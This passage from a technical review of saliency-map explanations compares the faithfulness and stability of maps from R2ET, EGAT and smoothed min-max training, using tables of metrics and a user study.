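A map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, even when it is unclear what an evaluation should measure. Edge-map collapse shows that stability alone does not make a map faithful. But stability and faithfulness don't have to conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites a result that smoothing an explanation can increase its faithfulness under some assumptions.

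Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET's maps with three measures that remove or keep features in order of importance:

- **Flip fraction** is the smallest share of features, removed from the top down, that changes the predicted class. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the average change in the class probability after removing the top features. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the average change after keeping only the top features. Lower is better.

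For tabular data, they average the last two measures over every possible number of top features. For images and graphs, they use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The table gives the three measures in that order.

| Dataset | Standard | Hessian penalty | R2ET, gaps only | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.24, 0.43, 0.18 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.50, 0.14 | 0.32, 0.46, 0.19 |
| Bank | 0.23, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.24, 0.07 |
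| COMPAS | 0.17, 0.37, 0.14 | 0.27, 0.42, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.40, 0.17 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.17 |
| MNIST | 0.37, 0.16, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.24, 0.18 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.19 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.23 |
| ADHD | 0.51, 0.05, 0.28 | 0.59, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.13, 0.37 | 0.48, 0.12, 0.26 |
| BP | 0.40, 0.06, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.24 | 0.43, 0.07, 0.29 | 0.42, 0.07, 0.29 |

Full R2ET beats standard training in comprehensiveness on all six datasets. It is better in flip fraction on three and worse on three, and it is better in sufficiency only on ADHD. None of these results resembles a collapse in faithfulness, and on MNIST the top features clearly matter more to the R2ET network than to the standard one. But the results don't show that R2ET makes maps more faithful in general, and they don't cover CIFAR-10.

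These measures are also unreliable for comparing different networks. On Adult, the Fast-AT network has the best sufficiency (0.08) and the worst comprehensiveness (0.14) of all the networks tested. A likely reason is that its output probabilities change little no matter which features are removed. Removing features in random order for the same network would provide a baseline, but the table doesn't include one.

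### Stable maps of spurious features

A network may rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer, such as grass in photographs of cows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that stabilizing such a network's maps doesn't stop it from relying on that feature. Chao Chen, the first author, also led the work on R2ET.

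The argument is correct, but the fault lies with the network. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass, a stable map that highlights the grass is accurate and useful because it exposes the problem. A map that highlighted the cow would look better but misrepresent how the classifier works. Asking for a map of the right features therefore makes sense only if training also changes which features the network uses.

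Their method, EGAT, tries to do this by combining adversarial training with a guide map that marks the image regions the network should use. One loss term keeps predictions and saliency maps similar under attack, and another pulls the saliency map toward the guide. The saliency maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients. People could draw the guides by hand, but EGAT uses a grayscale copy of the image by default. The grayscale guide brings back ART's problem with brightness, since it gives a bright background a high score.

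Chen, Chen and colleagues tested how much the guide matters by measuring accuracy on photographs from other collections, where spurious cues may no longer hold. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its values match those for networks trained on the Caltech101 collection, although the paper's caption has VOC2007.

| Guide map | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale image | 38.15 | 39.04 | 46.59 |
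| Grayscale image with heavy noise | 36.86 | 37.42 | 40.96 |
| Human-labeled | 40.19 | 45.44 | 56.80 |

Human-labeled guides raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points, which suggests that they steered the networks toward features that generalize. The grayscale guide is a weak substitute. In a separate comparison on eight photo datasets, adding it improved comprehensiveness on four and sufficiency on only two. Chen, Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the guide significantly improves interpretability.

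### Stability relative to the output

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that ordinary min-max training made maps more stable by one measure and less stable by another. Under Gaussian noise, the structural similarity between clean and noisy maps rose. They call this input-side stability. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. Its measure, relative output stability (ROS), is

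$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(I(x)-I(x')\big)/I(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|f(x)-f(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, $f$ is the vector of class scores, and the division by $I(x)$ applies to each pixel separately. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, and a high value means that the map changes a lot while the scores barely move.

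Their remedy is to smooth the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter blurs each feature map, a learned layer mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the originals. The table gives clean accuracy, sparsity and ROS for gradient maps. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the importance.

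| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.9%, 0.54, 11.03 | 90.9%, 0.49, 2.33 | 96.3%, 0.51, 2.74 |
| Min-max | 79.9%, 0.74, 13.12 | 80.5%, 0.68, 2.55 | 70.8%, 0.53, 2.88 |
| Min-max + smoothing | 80.3%, 0.73, 11.77 | 80.8%, 0.67, 2.54 | 66.6%, 0.54, 2.77 |

Smoothing undid about two thirds of the increase in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on Imagenette, where it also lowered accuracy by four points. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. For IG maps on CIFAR-10, the main results list an ROS of 4.36 with smoothing, but a later table in the same paper lists 4.16. The standard network's ROS of 4.25 lies between the two, so it is unclear whether smoothing fully reversed the increase.

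ROS may also exaggerate the harm from min-max training. Suppose a map changes from $(0.4,\,0.1)$ to $(0.3,\,0.2)$ while the model's output scores move by 0.5, which gives a ratio of 2.1. If training halves the movement of the output scores and the map changes as much as before, the ratio doubles. Sparse maps can also raise the ratio because the formula divides each pixel's change by its original saliency. If the output scores again move by 0.5, a change from $(0.49,\,0.01)$ to $(0.39,\,0.11)$ is equally large in absolute terms but gives a ratio of 20. Min-max training makes output scores less sensitive and maps sparser, so ROS could rise even if the maps changed less.

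Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the most important pixels with noisy estimates from neighboring pixels, so the images look more natural than partly black ones. For gradient maps, smoothing raised the score slightly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette. For IG maps, it lowered the score on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28.

Finally, they showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

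| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Min-max | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Min-max + smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the smoothed maps, but they could not check whether any map matched the network's behavior. They also gave the lowest trust ratings to the standard networks, which were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on both datasets.
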